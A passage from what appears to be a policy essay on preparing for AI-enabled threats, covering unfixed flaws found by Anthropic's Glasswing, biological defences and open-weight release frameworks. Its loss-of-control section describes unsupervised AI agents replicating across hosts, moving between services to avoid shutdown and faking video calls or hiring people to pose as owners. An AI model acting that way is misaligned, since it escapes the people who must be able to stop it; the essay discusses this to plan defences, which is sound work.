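| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while Garrity's includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 12% of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and 4% by Garrity's. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells data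 about flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, but by either count most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

The backlog looks somewhat less alarming given how recent many of the reports were. Figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) imply that maintainers had received only about 2,300 reports by early September. More than half of the reports were therefore less than two months old in November, and the industry normally allows 90 days for a fix. But even if all 629 fixes were for the older reports, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them.

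Maintainers also lose time on poor reports. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. The lead maintainer of curl examined 34 of 45 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings that way. If Claude rates nearly everything as urgent, its ratings do little to help volunteers decide what to fix first.

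Organisations then take a median of 87 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Yet 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. If organisations install fixes at a steady rate with an 87-day median, about 95% of them are still exposed after a week.

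If maintainers take the full 90 days to write a fix and the median organisation takes 87 more to install it, half of all organisations are still exposed after almost six months, by which time a four-month lag would have run out. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, which would bring the total down to a little over three months. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

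### What faster repair would take

Open-source maintainers need more help. If each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a fix takes 16 hours of skilled work, fixing them all would take about 40 people one year and cost about $8 million, at $200,000 per person. A government or a large software company could easily afford that. Finding people who know the code would be harder, because the flaws are spread over 680 projects.

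Better reports would also save time. Cornelißen's own team runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws and reproduces every finding before contacting a maintainer. The team has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the team counted the results itself, but they suggest that maintainers respond well when somebody else has done the checking. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that instead lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. It delivers more reports but leaves maintainers with more of the work.

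Companies that control their own software can move faster. Anthropic's customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, using a tool that scans and repairs it. Oracle now releases security fixes monthly instead of quarterly, according to The Next Web. If fixes become ready evenly through the year, the change cuts their average wait for release from about six weeks to two.

Organisations that receive the fixes have to choose which to install first. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that attackers concentrate on a small share of flaws, so a hospital with two technicians can get much of the benefit by fixing those. However, attackers may use a wider range of flaws as AI makes exploits cheaper, so Anthropic also recommends measures that work even when a fix is missing, such as secure default settings, a second login step,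 and logs that help staff notice a break-in.

### Biology: defences that take years

The buffer for biology may already be partly used up. Toner thought it had begun when OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Later evidence from written tests and laboratory trials is mixed. The main defences are well known, but most take longer to build than a lag of four to seven months. The lead times below are rough.

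| Defence | Present status | Main costs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Many large suppliers do it voluntarily | Staff to examine suspicious orders | Months, once a law requires it |
| Early detection | Some places test wastewater for known diseases | Regular sampling and genetic sequencing | A year or more for a national network |
| Protective equipment | Governments and hospitals hold limited stocks | Buying, storing and replacing it | Months, and before an outbreak |
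| Cleaner indoor air | Few ordinary buildings aim to prevent infection | Filters, ventilation and electricity | Weeks for portable filters, years for whole buildings |
| Rapid vaccines | About 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccines | Research, trials and spare factories | Years of investment to reach 100 days |

Synthesis screening means checking whether a customer has ordered DNA that could help make a dangerous organism, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening is cheap, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so voluntary screening leaves a large gap. Toner recommends rules like those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. Screening software is also less reliable at catching designs that don't resemble any known danger.

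Early detection matters because outbreaks grow quickly. In the earlier hypothetical outbreak, where new cases double every five days, finding the disease 20 days sooner would mean one-sixteenth as many new cases to deal with. Health workers can find an unfamiliar disease early only if they look for unusual genetic material in general, which costs more than testing for a list of known viruses.

Even a very fast vaccine would come too late without equipment to slow the disease in the meantime. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If respirators and cleaner air reduced the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 1.2, the hypothetical outbreak would produce about 40 new cases on day 100 instead of a million.

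A rich country can afford that equipment. Reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers, such as nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff, would cost $600 million at $30 each, or $60 million a year if they last ten years. The government has to buy them beforehand, because every country will want them once an outbreak starts.

Cleaner air protects people who don't know that they are in danger. In a standard model of airborne infection, the chance that somebody catches a disease in a shared room is

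$$P = 1 - e^{-k/Q}$$

where $Q$ is the flow of clean air and $k$ depends on how infectious the other people are and how long everyone stays. If the chance is 20%, doubling the clean air reduces it to about 11%, and quadrupling it reduces it to about 5%. This does nothing against diseases that spread by touch or through food, and people would still infect one another at home. But it would also reduce ordinary flu, so a government could justify much of the cost even if nobody ever attacked.

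### Loss of control: stopping agents that nobody supervises

Preparation for runaway agents is the least developed. Toner excludes AI takeover from the case for adaptation because people have no experience of handling machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss takeover mainly as a gradual process in which institutions hand decisions to AI. They suggest that agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities act against companies, but this works only when there is an organisation that they can order to act.

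When a copy runs on rented machines, the company hosting it can shut it down. Governments could require cloud companies to know who pays for large amounts of computing power, keep records of activity, and have an emergency contact who can answer urgent requests and stop a customer's machines at any hour. This would have to include weekends, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were moving their software between services on a weekend. These duties would cost small hosts proportionately more than large ones, and would do nothing about copies on private or stolen hardware.

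Unsupervised agents are hard to detect because they look much like legitimate automated businesses. Both may run all night, open accounts and pay bills without a person logging in. Bernardi and colleagues mention identifiers and activity logs for AI agents, which would let a host focus on agents with no registered owner. The host could then ask a responsible person to come forward. A capable agent might fake a video call or hire somebody to answer, so the host would sometimes need to check in person.

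A plan to shut agents down should specify who can give the order and which hosts must act together. If hosts act one at a time, the agents can move to machines that are still running. Hosts also need to save evidence before deleting anything. They need to avoid blocking every user of the same weights, since a hospital might be running a legitimate copy.

All of this is harder if only some hosts cooperate. In the earlier example, where the number of copies increases by 20% a month, people have to remove about 17% of them each month to stop the growth. If only 60% of the copies run on cooperative hosts, those hosts have to remove about 28% of their copies a month. This assumes the copies stay spread across both kinds of host. If the copies learn to avoid cooperative hosts, their number can keep growing at the full 20% a month on the others.

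### Open-weight risk frameworks

Some developers now take society's defences into account when they decide whether to publish a model. Tse and colleagues ask them to consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced team could make it do, and how well society could withstand and recover from the harm. A model is too dangerous when its risks exceed what society can absorb at the time of release. An unacceptable model could therefore become acceptable a few years later, after defences have improved.

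This is a sensible approach to release, but it gives the developer a lot of discretion. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and give no scale for measuring resilience. They refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a published model reaches every society at once. A developer could justify release by pointing to well-defended banks in one country while hospitals in another remained exposed.

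Tse and colleagues also argue that open release can increase resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it locally. They acknowledge that this reduces overall risk only if defences spread faster than capabilities improve and attackers get access. Project Glasswing's backlog is a reason to doubt that defences will spread that fast by default, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

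Özcan and colleagues take a stricter approach, in which developers openly release more capable models only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks. They assign the job of investing in resilience mainly to governments and public institutions. Governments could make either framework easier to check by setting measurable conditions, such as the share of hospitals that install urgent fixes within a week or the number of cloud hosts that can stop a customer's machines within an hour.

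### Institutions that could use the time

Defenders can't plan around the lag unless somebody measures it regularly. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time and intends to keep tracking it. CAISI makes similar comparisons. But AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so biology and autonomous replication need their own measurements. Hospitals and power companies also need the results translated into a date by which to be ready.

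Governments also need to hear about incidents. Bernardi and colleagues recommend reporting systems and protection for whistleblowers, and note that AI's role in harm is often indirect and hard to trace. Most existing reporting duties fall on developers, who have no information about private copies, so victims and hosting companies would have to report as well, ideally to a body that could compare cases from several countries.

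Early access to strong models lets defenders start before attackers do. Anthropic has given 150 more organisations access to Mythos, and its programme for verified security professionals lets them use its models without some of the usual restrictions. Such verification might have spared Hugging Face's engineers the refusals they met after the break-in. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI argues that restricted access leaves out open-source developers and small security teams. The criticism is fair, but a small hospital would probably benefit more if its software suppliers had access and were obliged to send it the fixes.

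### Where preparation may fail

Some attacks may have no affordable defence. An attacker chooses one target and one method, while defenders have to pay to protect every target against every method. Giving 100,000 small organisations $20,000 each of extra security would cost $2 billion a year, even if a single attack cost only $1,000. A rich country could pay that, but it might not be able to protect every building against a disease that spreads easily, kills slowly and resists every available treatment.

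There could also be too little time to prepare. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of superintelligent systems. The same officials, engineers and factories would have to deal with all of them at once. A four-month lag might then contain as much progress as several years do now.

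Superintelligence creates a further problem, because preparation usually depends on knowing what to prepare for. A superintelligent copy might find a method of attack that nobody had forecast, which would make $F$ negative. Defences aimed at particular methods would then fail, though broader ones would probably work better. Backup generators help a hospital whatever caused the power cut, and an air filter removes particles whoever or whatever designed the virus they carry. But an intelligent enough attacker could study these defences and look for ways around them, and none of them would stop a system that had already gained control of the people or companies operating them.

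### Does resilience excuse reckless release?

Critics can object that talk of resilience moves responsibility from the company that creates a danger to everyone who has to live with it. A developer could publish a dangerous model, point to government spending on defence, and blame the victims for not installing fixes in time. This gets worse if the developer is allowed to count defences that nobody has built yet when deciding whether to release a model.

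The objection is a good one against replacing restraint with resilience, but Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside controls on models. They compare this with climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. They cite an estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Toner likewise supports delaying open releases somewhat, provided that people use the time to prepare.

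Refusing to prepare wouldn't make careless developers more careful, either. A company abroad can publish a model whether or not hospitals in other countries have prepared, and those hospitals will need working defences when it does. Governments can reduce the temptation to release too early by having someone other than the developer judge whether society is ready, counting only the defences that already work. They could also make developers help pay for the repairs, so that publishing a dangerous model early would cost them money.
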